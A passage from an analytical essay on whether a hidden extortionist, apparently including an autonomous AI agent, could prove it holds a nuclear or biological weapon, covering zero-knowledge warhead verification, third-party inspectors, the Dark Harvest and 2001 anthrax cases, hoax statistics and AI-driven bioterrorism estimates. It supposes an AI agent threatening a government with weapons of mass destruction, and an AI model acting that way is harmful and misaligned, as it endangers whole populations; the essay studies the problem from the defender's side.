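They also point out that a failed test can reveal secrets. If the neutron source never switched on, the tubes would still contain only the preload, and the inspector could work out the whole image from it. A slight misalignment would show up as edges. Philippe and colleagues see an advantage in this, since an owner who cheats risks exposing the design. But an honest owner could also lose secrets by accident. Glaser and Goldston propose photographing the tubes after the test without developing the film. The owner can then check the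 tubes in private before releasing them, and the inspector can use the photographs to confirm that nobody altered the tubes.

Repeating a test can also undermine secrecy. A rival method from MIT passes X-rays through the warhead and a secret foil, and records a single number each time. Fichtlscherer and colleagues show how to reconstruct a simple symmetrical object from enough single-number measurements. They leave the foil out of their calculations, so they haven't broken the full method. Still, the warhead's owner would have good reason to limit how many angles an inspector can request.

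### Aluminium and steel cubes

Most of the early results came from computer simulations, but in 2016 Philippe and colleagues tested the method on real objects at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. As stand-ins for warheads, they used patterns of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood. The team fired neutrons through each pattern at seven preloaded tubes, and repeated this ten times to reach a total of about 1,200 bubbles per tube.

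When the test object matched the reference, the result was flat. Chance alone would produce a result at least that uneven 47 per cent of the time. The team then tried four fakes. The method easily caught three of them, which were made by swapping the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube and removing a steel cube. Chance would produce results as uneven as those less than once in a quadrillion tests.

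The fourth fake had one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, and the result was marginal. A genuine object would look that uneven 1.3 per cent of the time. An inspector who rejected anything below 5 per cent would have caught the fake, but would also have rejected 1 genuine object in 20. An inspector with a 1 per cent threshold would have accepted it. More bubbles or repeated tests should make such a fake easier to detect.

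The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. Princeton University (2016) listed the remaining questions, including how to obtain and confirm a reference warhead, how to keep both sides confident in the preloaded detectors, and whether anyone could safely use the method on real warheads.

### A theory that covers DNA as well

The marble protocol leaks a little information about the bags. If the buckets could start with at most 999 marbles and Bob counts 1,030, he knows that each bag held at least 31. *Physical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Physical Properties* (Fisch, Freund and Naor, 2014) fixes this by having Alice prepare two pairs of buckets at a time, the second with exactly 1,000 more marbles per bucket than the first. She uses whichever pair will end up with between 1,000 and 1,999 marbles in each bucket. Every total in that range is then equally likely, whatever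 was in the bags, so Bob learns only that the bags held the same number.

They also set out a general theory of such proofs. In a digital proof, the prover usually knows something the verifier doesn't. In a physical proof, the prover may know no more about the object than the verifier, but controls who may touch and measure it.

In one of their examples, a suspect wants to show that their DNA doesn't match DNA from a crime scene, without giving the police their profile. The police and a defence team jointly prepare two test tubes, one for each sample. The defence puts a uniquely patterned seal on each tube, and the police cover the seals so nobody can tell the tubes apart. The police then hand one tube to the defence at random. The defence analyses it and writes down which sample it is, but keeps the answer hidden until the police uncover the seal. If the seal isn't one of the originals,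 the police have switched the tube, and the defence stops without revealing its answer.

If the two profiles differ, the defence always gets the answer right. If they are the same, the defence can only guess, and repeating the test would soon expose the guessing. The police learn only that the profiles differ, and nothing else about the suspect's DNA. The same idea could clear a village of 400 people if the defence can find the crime-scene sample among 401 tubes. Fisch and colleagues worked this out on paper and did not test it in a laboratory.

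Their theory assumes that the verifier won't cheat if it would get caught. This is reasonable for an inspector who could smash open a sealed box but would wreck a treaty by doing so. It is a very bad assumption for extortion, because a government that got close enough to inspect a hidden bomb would seize it and wouldn't mind getting caught.

### What a hidden sender cannot provide

All these methods require the object to be present. Even an object that everyone can see may be impossible to inspect without its owner's help. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) considers how one satellite could check another for nuclear weapons from close by, and finds that the owner could easily evade the inspection. The proposal therefore depends on a treaty that requires the owner to keep the satellite's orbit steady. A target doesn't even know where a hidden weapon is,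 and the sender wants to keep its location secret.

Both sides also need to trust the equipment. In Philippe and colleagues' design, the inspector takes some of the detectors home to test them, monitors the neutron source with a separate instrument and retests some of the tubes after use. A hidden sender would have to supply everything itself. A video of a perfect test wouldn't be proof, because the sender could have filmed it with faulty detectors or made it up. Letting the target make the random choices by email wouldn't help, because the target couldn't tell whether anyone had followed them.

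A genuine reference object is even harder to provide. Marleau and colleagues note that a hundred identical empty containers could pass every comparison. A comparison proves that an object is a warhead only if the inspectors already know that the reference is one. In *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, Hecla and Danagoulian (2017) propose getting a reference by making an unannounced visit to a missile base and picking a warhead at random from one of the missiles. Both sides would then guard it together. Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013) suggests comparing many warheads instead, including some that the inspector picks from deployed missiles. At least some of the warheads on deployed missiles must be real, so if all the warheads compared are identical, they are all real.

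Both solutions rely on a nuclear arsenal that everyone already believes is real. A sender with one home-made bomb has no warhead known to be genuine to compare it with. If the sender claimed to have stolen a known type of warhead, the country that made the warhead would have a reference but could also count its stock, much as the company did at Wilmington.

A target should therefore infer very little from a refusal to allow an inspection, because a sender with a real weapon would almost certainly refuse too. The sender may even want the target to be uncertain. Marleau and colleagues recall that Saddam Hussein said he had wanted his neighbours to think he had nuclear weapons, while expecting the CIA to work out that he didn't.

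### Physical proofs at a distance

*Virtual Proofs of Reality and their Physical Implementation* (Rührmair, Martinez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2015) comes closer to what a hidden sender would need. It describes ways to prove a physical fact over a digital connection, without secret keys or a sensor that the other side trusts. One proof uses a chip whose answers to digital questions change unpredictably with temperature. The verifier records the chip's answers at many temperatures, then gives the chip to the prover. Later, the verifier sends some of the questions again. The answers match those recorded at the temperature the prover claims only if the chip is at that temperature. The team also proved how far apart two objects were, and that somebody had irreversibly destroyed the outer layer of another object.

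In each of these proofs, the verifier had made the objects and measured them beforehand. A target would therefore have to get a chip to the hidden agent, and even then the proof would be only about that chip. It could show that the chip was cold, but not that there was a bomb beside it.

Rührmair and colleagues briefly discuss, but did not build, a version in which the prover makes the object and publishes a description of how it behaves. The verifier would check that the answers were correct and arrived faster than a simulation could produce them. This version would suit a hidden sender badly, because a quick answer limits how far away the sender can be. Light travels about 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so if the round trip takes less than that, the sender must be less than 1,500 kilometres away.

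Another proposal is to prove things about records instead of measuring objects. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes giving every American and Russian warhead a digital "passport". Whenever someone moved or repaired a warhead, its owner would send the other country a hash commitment to the new entry, along with a zero-knowledge proof that the entry followed the treaty's rules. Each entry would contain the hash of the previous one, so nobody could change earlier entries without being detected. At agreed times, either country could ask to see selected details, such as where a repair took place. In tests, a proof took just over half an hour to produce and less than 25 milliseconds to check.

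The proof shows that the records obey the rules, but somebody could write a consistent passport for a warhead that didn't exist. Perry and Zhukov expect the two countries' records to be accurate because each needs to keep track of its own weapons, and because satellites and spies might expose false records. They still say that the system would have to work alongside on-site inspections. A hidden agent doesn't have these reasons to keep accurate records, and no inspectors check them.

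### When two AI systems can inspect each other

The Effective Altruism Foundation, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggested another use for physical proofs in its 2019 research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems. Two robots that can read each other's code might each have to press a button to cooperate or defect. Even if one robot's code instructs it to cooperate, the other can't be sure that the code controls the finger on the button. The agenda calls this a "credibility gap" and says physical zero-knowledge proofs may help close it.

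This is only a suggestion and does not come with a protocol. It seems most promising for machines that people could put in the same laboratory, perhaps alongside a reference machine known to act on its code. It would also mainly help a machine prove its resolve, meaning what it was going to do. A hidden agent would have to reveal its hardware to use such a proof.

### Sending someone else to look

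Fisch and colleagues judge a protocol by comparing it with an imaginary third party who examines the object and tells the verifier only whether the claim is true. A hidden sender might look for a real third party, such as a respected laboratory, to examine the weapon and report that it was genuine, so that the government wouldn't have to see it. The laboratory could use its own instruments, and it wouldn't need a reference warhead or a zero-knowledge protocol if the sender let it look inside.

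But somebody would have to take the inspectors to the weapon, and the inspectors would return with information the government badly wanted. It could question them, follow them on a second visit or go to court. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda raises the question of what would make both sides in a dispute trust a third party's judgement. That would be hard here, because the sender needs inspectors who would keep the location of a weapon of mass destruction from the people it threatened, and the government would have good reason to doubt anyone who agreed to that.

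The inspectors also couldn't pass on their certainty by recording a zero-knowledge proof. *ZKPs* (Kassaras and Maglaras, 2020) explains that an outsider has to ask new questions. A government that couldn't ask its own would have to rely on the inspectors' honesty and skill. If 1 bluffer in 20 could fool, bribe or frighten them, their report would have a likelihood ratio of at most 20. That would raise the probability that a threat was real from 1 in 350 to only about 5 per cent.

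A rival nuclear power might be a better choice for the sender. Its experts could recognise a warhead, and the target couldn't easily force them to talk. But the rival might gain from the target's surrender, which would make its report suspect. If the target did believe the report, it would also know that the rival had found the weapon and left it in the sender's hands. The target could then put pressure on the rival's government, which, unlike the sender, isn't hidden.

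Even an honest report would go out of date. Treaty inspectors use seals and continuous guards because an owner could otherwise swap an object as soon as they left. Without seals or guards, a report would show only that a weapon existed on the day of the visit, not that the sender still had it or had ever controlled it. The reporter who dug up Basayev's caesium in Moscow was a third party of sorts, but the Russian government could test the package itself.

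## Why possession of a pathogen is especially hard to prove

In October 1981 the British government was also able to test an anonymous group's evidence. During the Second World War its scientists had exploded anthrax bombs on Gruinard, a small uninhabited island off north-west Scotland, and the government had told visitors to keep away ever since. The group, which called its campaign Operation Dark Harvest, wrote to newsrooms demanding that the government clean up the island. It claimed to have collected 300 pounds of contaminated soil and said it would leave the soil around the country over the next year. It wrote that the first delivery had gone to Porton Down, the military laboratory that had run the tests.

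Officials suspected a hoax, and a first search of Porton Down found nothing, according to the magazine New Statesman. A second search found a bucket of soil that tested positive for anthrax. Another bucket soon turned up in Blackpool, where the governing Conservative Party was holding its conference. The Ferret, a Scottish investigative news site, reports that government scientists found no anthrax in that one. Several more packages of earth appeared elsewhere, which Time's *Biological Warfare* attributed to pranksters.

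Dark Harvest is probably the clearest public case of an anonymous group proving that it held a dangerous pathogen, but the proof covered only one ten-pound bucket. Time noted that, if the group was telling the truth, another 280 pounds lay hidden somewhere in Britain. The clean bucket in Blackpool could mean that the group had very little contaminated soil, or that the spores were unevenly spread.

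The soil was also far from being a weapon. Officials had concluded in 1971 that the spores had sunk below the surface and were presumably harmless if left undisturbed. A few people had ignored the warning signs and walked around the island unharmed.

Even the soil's origin is uncertain. Tests matched it to Gruinard, but when the group ended its campaign, it said the soil had come from the nearby mainland. The Ministry of Defence publicly dismissed this claim, but in a private memo that The Ferret has seen, the head of Porton Down's research establishment admitted that anthrax might have drifted over the coast during the wartime tests. Another official advised against disturbing "the sleeping dog", and as far as anyone knows, the ministry never tested the mainland. A target may therefore have its own reasons not to check a claim.

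The police never identified the group, and the government decontaminated the island in 1986. New Statesman calls the campaign an unqualified success. But Dark Harvest had two advantages that few extortionists share. The government already knew there was anthrax on Gruinard, because the government had put it there. It could also meet the demand by destroying the source of the threat, so giving in made everybody safer. A sender who claimed to have made a pathogen from scratch would have neither advantage.

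### Senders who are sincere and wrong

A target that accepts that a sender has an organism still has to ask whether the organism is alive and dangerous, whether there is enough of it, and whether the sender could expose people to it. *Informing Threat Awareness at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology* (LaLonde, Tobias and colleagues, 2024), a study for American intelligence officials, treats a biological agent and a way of delivering it as separate parts of a weapon. It also distinguishes knowledge from the hands-on skill, equipment and materials needed to apply it. A sender could have most of these and still be unable to hurt anyone.

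The sender may wrongly believe it has a working pathogen. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had released biological agents about a dozen times in the preceding years. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz, 2003) reports that nobody noticed until the cult's leaders went on trial, because the group had inadvertently used harmless versions. If Aum had sent the Japanese government a threat letter at the time, an analyst would have found no signs of a bluff in it, because the cult sincerely believed its weapon worked.

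Governments have been wrong about their own programmes too. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission found that the committee overseeing the country's chemical and biological programme had approved large sums for work it did not understand. The programme's managers misled Presidents F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela about its purpose. In 1990 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev secretly ordered the organisation behind much of the Soviet programme to stop its weapons research. The organisation's director had a loophole written into the order and then kept the order from the heads of his institutes.

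Those leaders could at least summon the scientists and cut their budgets. An AI agent that relied on people for physical work might have no good way to check whether they had done what they claimed. Even an agent that never lied could pass on someone else's lie or mistake.

### What outsiders can see

In October 2006 North Korea announced that it would test a nuclear weapon, and six days later it tested one. The explosion was small, but seismic stations around the world recorded it, so other governments didn't have to rely on North Korea's word.

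Koblentz cites a report that North Korea behaved aggressively in the late 1960s because its leaders thought their new chemical and biological weapons would deter a strong American response. The United States didn't know about the weapons and responded forcefully, and North Korea's leaders moderated their behaviour.

No instrument can detect a pathogen from far away the way a seismometer detects a nuclear test. Much of the equipment also has ordinary uses in medicine and industry, so a photograph of a building is weak evidence. A senior CIA analyst told Congress in 1999 that biological weapons were arguably the most daunting challenge for intelligence collectors and analysts.

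The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how much a rival can miss. When President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, he promised that the intelligence agencies would keep watching other countries' programmes. A year later, an internal government review described useful intelligence on Soviet production and stockpiling as "nonexistent". The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its programme. Britain and the United States only learned how badly they had underestimated it in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major Soviet institute, defected to Britain. They then doubled their estimate of the number of facilities.

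American intelligence also underestimated Iraq's biological weapons programme, and later overestimated it. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies knew enough for the military to vaccinate some of its troops, but they missed Iraq's main production plant. A senior defence official later said that even the most alarmed people hadn't thought Iraq was so advanced. By 2003 the agencies wrongly believed that Iraq had stocks of biological agents and a larger programme than before the Gulf War.

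The CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency presented two trailers found soon after the invasion as the strongest evidence yet of a hidden programme. Other American and British experts disagreed, and the leading alternative explanation was that the trailers made hydrogen for weather balloons. Koblentz wrote during this dispute. Later inquiries found no stocks and no active programme. The Iraqi defector whose account of mobile laboratories had done most to persuade the Americans admitted in 2011 that he had made it up.

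One defector provided the best evidence about the Soviet programme, and another provided some of the worst evidence about Iraq's. Nobody in the West could easily check the inside knowledge that either claimed to have. The earlier failure in Iraq probably made the later one more likely. Analysts who knew that Iraq had once hidden a large programme could explain away a search that found nothing, since a well-hidden programme would give the same result.

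All these agencies knew which country to look at, and they had satellites, spies and sometimes inspectors. A government judging a hidden agent's claim would start with much less.

A government might also act on very weak evidence. In August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that officials believed was helping al-Qaeda get chemical weapons. Some in the administration doubted the intelligence. The national security adviser, Sandy Berger, asked what the administration would say if it spared the plant and somebody then released nerve gas in the New York subway. A bluff about a pathogen could put similar pressure on a government, and its response might harm the staff of an innocent laboratory.

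### Why secrecy weakens the threat

Koblentz argues that biological weapons make poor strategic deterrents, even though they might kill as many people as nuclear weapons. Scientists understand the effects of nuclear weapons well, and there is no effective defence against them. The effects of a biological weapon are delayed, variable and hard to predict, and the other side may be able to limit them with vaccines, treatments and other public health measures. The attacker therefore relies on surprise, which requires secrecy. As with CANOPY WING, the American electronic warfare programme, revealing enough detail to make the threat believable would also help the enemy prepare.

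Iraq once had a close equivalent of the doomsday machine in Dr. Strangelove. During the 1991 Gulf War, it kept a secret reserve of missiles with chemical and biological warheads. The commanders had permission to launch them if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad or if they lost contact with the leadership there. The United States and Israel learned of this policy from Iraqi officials four years later, so it can't have deterred either of them.

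A disclosure helps the target more if the target can use it quickly. Koblentz wrote that a new vaccine typically took eight to ten years to develop, but in 2020 companies developed COVID-19 vaccines in less than a year, so his argument may be stronger now than when he made it. Getting people to accept a vaccine can still be difficult. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States started vaccinating people in case Iraq used smallpox. By late 2003 it had vaccinated more than 500,000 soldiers and military health workers, but fewer than 40,000 of the 440,000 civilians it had hoped to reach.

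The political scientist Susan Martin took the opposite view in 2002, arguing that biological weapons would let even small states deter threats to their vital interests and keep major powers from intervening. She expected them to affect world politics even more than nuclear weapons, because they are easier to get. Koblentz accepts that they may deter biological attacks and add something to a state's general ability to deter.

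Martin's argument has some force, because a government might hold back from attacking a country it merely suspected of having such weapons, and that country would then benefit without proving anything. But American leaders believed in 2003 that Iraq had biological weapons, and gave this as one of their reasons for invading. This is only one case, and they may have thought their troops were well enough protected, but it suggests that being believed can be dangerous. An extortionist also needs more than deterrence, because it has to make the target do something.

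### An outbreak as evidence

A sender might point to an outbreak and claim to have caused it. But people fall ill some time after exposure, and most of the diseases that worry governments have early symptoms like those of many other illnesses. By the time doctors recognise an outbreak, it may have spread well beyond the people first infected.

A deliberate outbreak is also hard to tell from a natural one. In 1984, 751 people in Oregon caught salmonella. Investigators didn't at first think the outbreak was deliberate, but they later learned that members of a religious group had contaminated restaurant salad bars. The first official account appeared in 1997.

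Outsiders may suspect the truth but be unable to establish it. In 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts disagreed for years about whether to believe them. In 1992, Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible.

Ashford, Kaiser and colleagues (2003), in *Planning against Biological Terrorism*, reviewed 1,099 outbreaks that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) investigated between 1988 and 1999. In 41 of them, including 12 on cruise ships, nobody ever identified the organism responsible. That is more than three unexplained outbreaks a year among those investigated by a single agency. A target should therefore treat a sender's claim to have caused a mysterious illness as weak evidence.

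Investigators had considered a deliberate cause in six cases. These included the one in Oregon, the poisoning of hospital laboratory staff in Texas by a colleague, a series of anthrax hoaxes, and a cluster of brain infections in New York in 1999 that turned out to be West Nile virus. Up to 26 days passed after the first illness before anyone recognised a problem.

An unexplained outbreak is weak evidence for a particular sender's claim. Ashford and colleagues recommend taking unusual outbreaks especially seriously in case somebody has caused them. This is sensible advice for doctors, who should investigate whether or not anyone has made a threat.

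### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American media offices and two US senators. CIDRAP's *NRC* (2011) reports 22 cases of anthrax, including five deaths. The letters carried the date of the 11 September attacks and Islamist slogans, but no demand. The spores proved that the sender had anthrax, but the government still didn't know who had sent them, whether the sender was connected to al-Qaeda or whether more letters would follow.

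The investigation was one of the largest in the FBI's history. The Justice Department counted 600,000 hours of work, more than 10,000 interviews and help from 29 laboratories. After seven years the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's institute for infectious diseases. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, the slogans gave a false impression of who the sender was.

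The FBI asked the National Academies, the country's leading scientific body, to review the laboratory work. *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that the reviewers agreed the FBI had correctly identified the strain. They also found genetic similarities between the spores in the letters and those in a flask at the army institute, which fitted the FBI's account. But the FBI had not fully explored other explanations for the similarities, and the data did not rule out other sources. The reviewers concluded that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to say definitely where the anthrax came from.

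The Justice Department replied that it had never relied on science alone, and that other evidence had supported the leads from the laboratory work. The two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested, because the reviewers had looked only at the science and offered no opinion on whether Ivins was guilty.

Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), later examined the genetic tests. GAO found in *Anthrax* (2014) that contractors had generally validated them properly, but the FBI had not measured how uncertain the results were. Scientists also didn't understand well enough how the bacteria mutate, in nature or in a laboratory, to know how much a shared mutation revealed about a sample's origin. GAO took no position on the FBI's conclusion either.

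Investigators of the 2001 anthrax letters had the spores and the envelopes, and still needed seven years to name a suspect. Genetic sequencing has improved a great deal since then, and a similar investigation would probably go faster today, but a government that had to answer a demand within days could not wait for that kind of certainty. Even a perfect genetic match would only help show where a sample came from, not how much more the sender had.

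### Hoaxes, and attackers who kept quiet

The largest public survey of biological threats and crimes before 2001 is by W. Seth Carus, of the US National Defense University. Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, which he kept updating until 2001, examined more than 270 alleged cases from the twentieth century. He sorted most of them by the kind of person responsible:

| Who was responsible | Alleged cases | Confirmed cases |
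|---|---|---|
| Terrorists | 54 | 27 |
| Criminals | 82 | 56 |
| Unclear | 113 | 97 |

Nearly all the confirmed cases in the last row were anthrax hoaxes, where "confirmed" means that somebody really did make the false threat. Unidentified hoaxers therefore account for about half of the 180 confirmed cases in the table.

Carus also found that virtually all bioterrorists tried to keep their use of biological agents secret, often because their plan depended on nobody realising that an outbreak was deliberate. The Oregon group and Aum Shinrikyo, for example, did not announce their attacks. People who claimed to have anthrax usually had none, so threats and attacks came largely from different groups. Governments therefore have good reason to doubt a typical biological threat, but an absence of threats shouldn't reassure them.

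Anthrax hoaxes were already common before the 2001 letters. CDC's *Bioterrorism Alleging Use of Anthrax and Interim Guidelines for Management* describes a series of them in the last two months of 1998. Health clinics in three states received letters that supposedly contained anthrax, and callers in California claimed to have contaminated the ventilation systems of several buildings.

*White Powder Scares Cost Law Enforcement Time, Money* (Hall, 2008) reports that American emergency services had responded to more than 30,000 incidents involving suspicious substances in seven years. None since the 2001 attacks had involved anthrax or anything nearly as dangerous. One former nuclear engineer received more than four years in prison for sending dozens of threatening letters, most containing baking soda.

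These figures can't give a reliable estimate of how often a biological threat is real. Many of the 30,000 incidents involved no threat, only someone worried about spilled powder. Nobody keeps an official count, and the unofficial ones barely overlap. In *Comparing Electronic News Media Reports of Potential Bioterrorism-Related Incidents*, Fajardo, Posid and colleagues looked at US white-powder incidents from June 2009 to May 2011. They found 538 in the CDC's records, 384 in the FBI's and 297 in online news reports. Only five of the incidents in the news could be matched to the CDC's records. The researchers had no evidence that any of the powders contained a biological weapon.

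Each false alarm can take up many responders' time. Fajardo and colleagues mention a powder in Utah that occupied 25 members of the fire department and an eight-person hazardous materials team. It turned out to be a silicon powder used in shipping. That team could test the powder, but if a message describes a pathogen stored somewhere else, officials have nothing to test and may never be able to close the case.

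### How AI changes the starting odds

The record so far favours scepticism, but a claim to have a pathogen is easier to believe than a claim to have an atomic bomb before anyone looks at the evidence for either. Biological weapons need less equipment than other weapons of mass destruction, which is why Shulman thought an AI would choose them. Koblentz cites a 1993 estimate by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that more than 100 countries could develop them. Iraq went from research to production of biological weapons in five years, about half the time a country typically needs to build a nuclear weapon.

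These comparisons concern states, which have laboratories, budgets and trained staff. Carus found many individuals and groups who wanted to cause mass casualties with disease but lacked the capability. He called bioterrorism a "low probability, potentially high consequence event".

This record is less reassuring as AI improves, because AI could supply some of what those people lacked. Early in 2024, LaLonde and colleagues judged it highly unlikely that AI would give dramatic capabilities to an unskilled person, and they recommended revisiting the question at least once a year. But in 2025 OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out a similar danger through testing. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the 2024 judgment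 is now mostly outdated.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated a 0.15 per cent chance each year of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a very small group. If future AI systems gave substantial practical help to people with science degrees, and nobody took further precautions, the figure might rise to about 1 per cent, which would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year.

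The second figure is a very rough estimate and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 13 per cent. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work, and their typical answers were slightly lower, rising from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. Righetti acknowledges that any such assessment depends heavily on subjective judgment. A sixfold or sevenfold rise would still matter a great deal to a government, even if the exact starting point is uncertain.

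These assessments are mostly about people who use AI as an adviser. An autonomous agent would have the opposite difficulty, since it might know more biology than any hoaxer but could not do physical lab work itself. A target should therefore raise its estimate of the agent's knowledge much more than its estimate of the chance that the agent has a pathogen.

AI also makes bluffing easier, so each threat could become less likely to be real even as real threats become more common. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 biological threat in 350 is real, the figure used earlier for nuclear threats, and that AI makes real threats seven times as common and bluffs ten times as common. There would then be 7 real threats for every 3,490 bluffs, or about 1 real threat in 500. Officials who judged the danger by how believable a typical threat was would conclude that it had fallen, even though the government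 faced seven times as many real threats.

The sevenfold increase comes from an estimate about attacks, and real threats might not increase as fast, because most of the attackers Carus studied never sent a threat. If future attackers behave the same way, AI could make biological attacks considerably more likely, and nearly all messages claiming to come from attackers could still be hoaxes.
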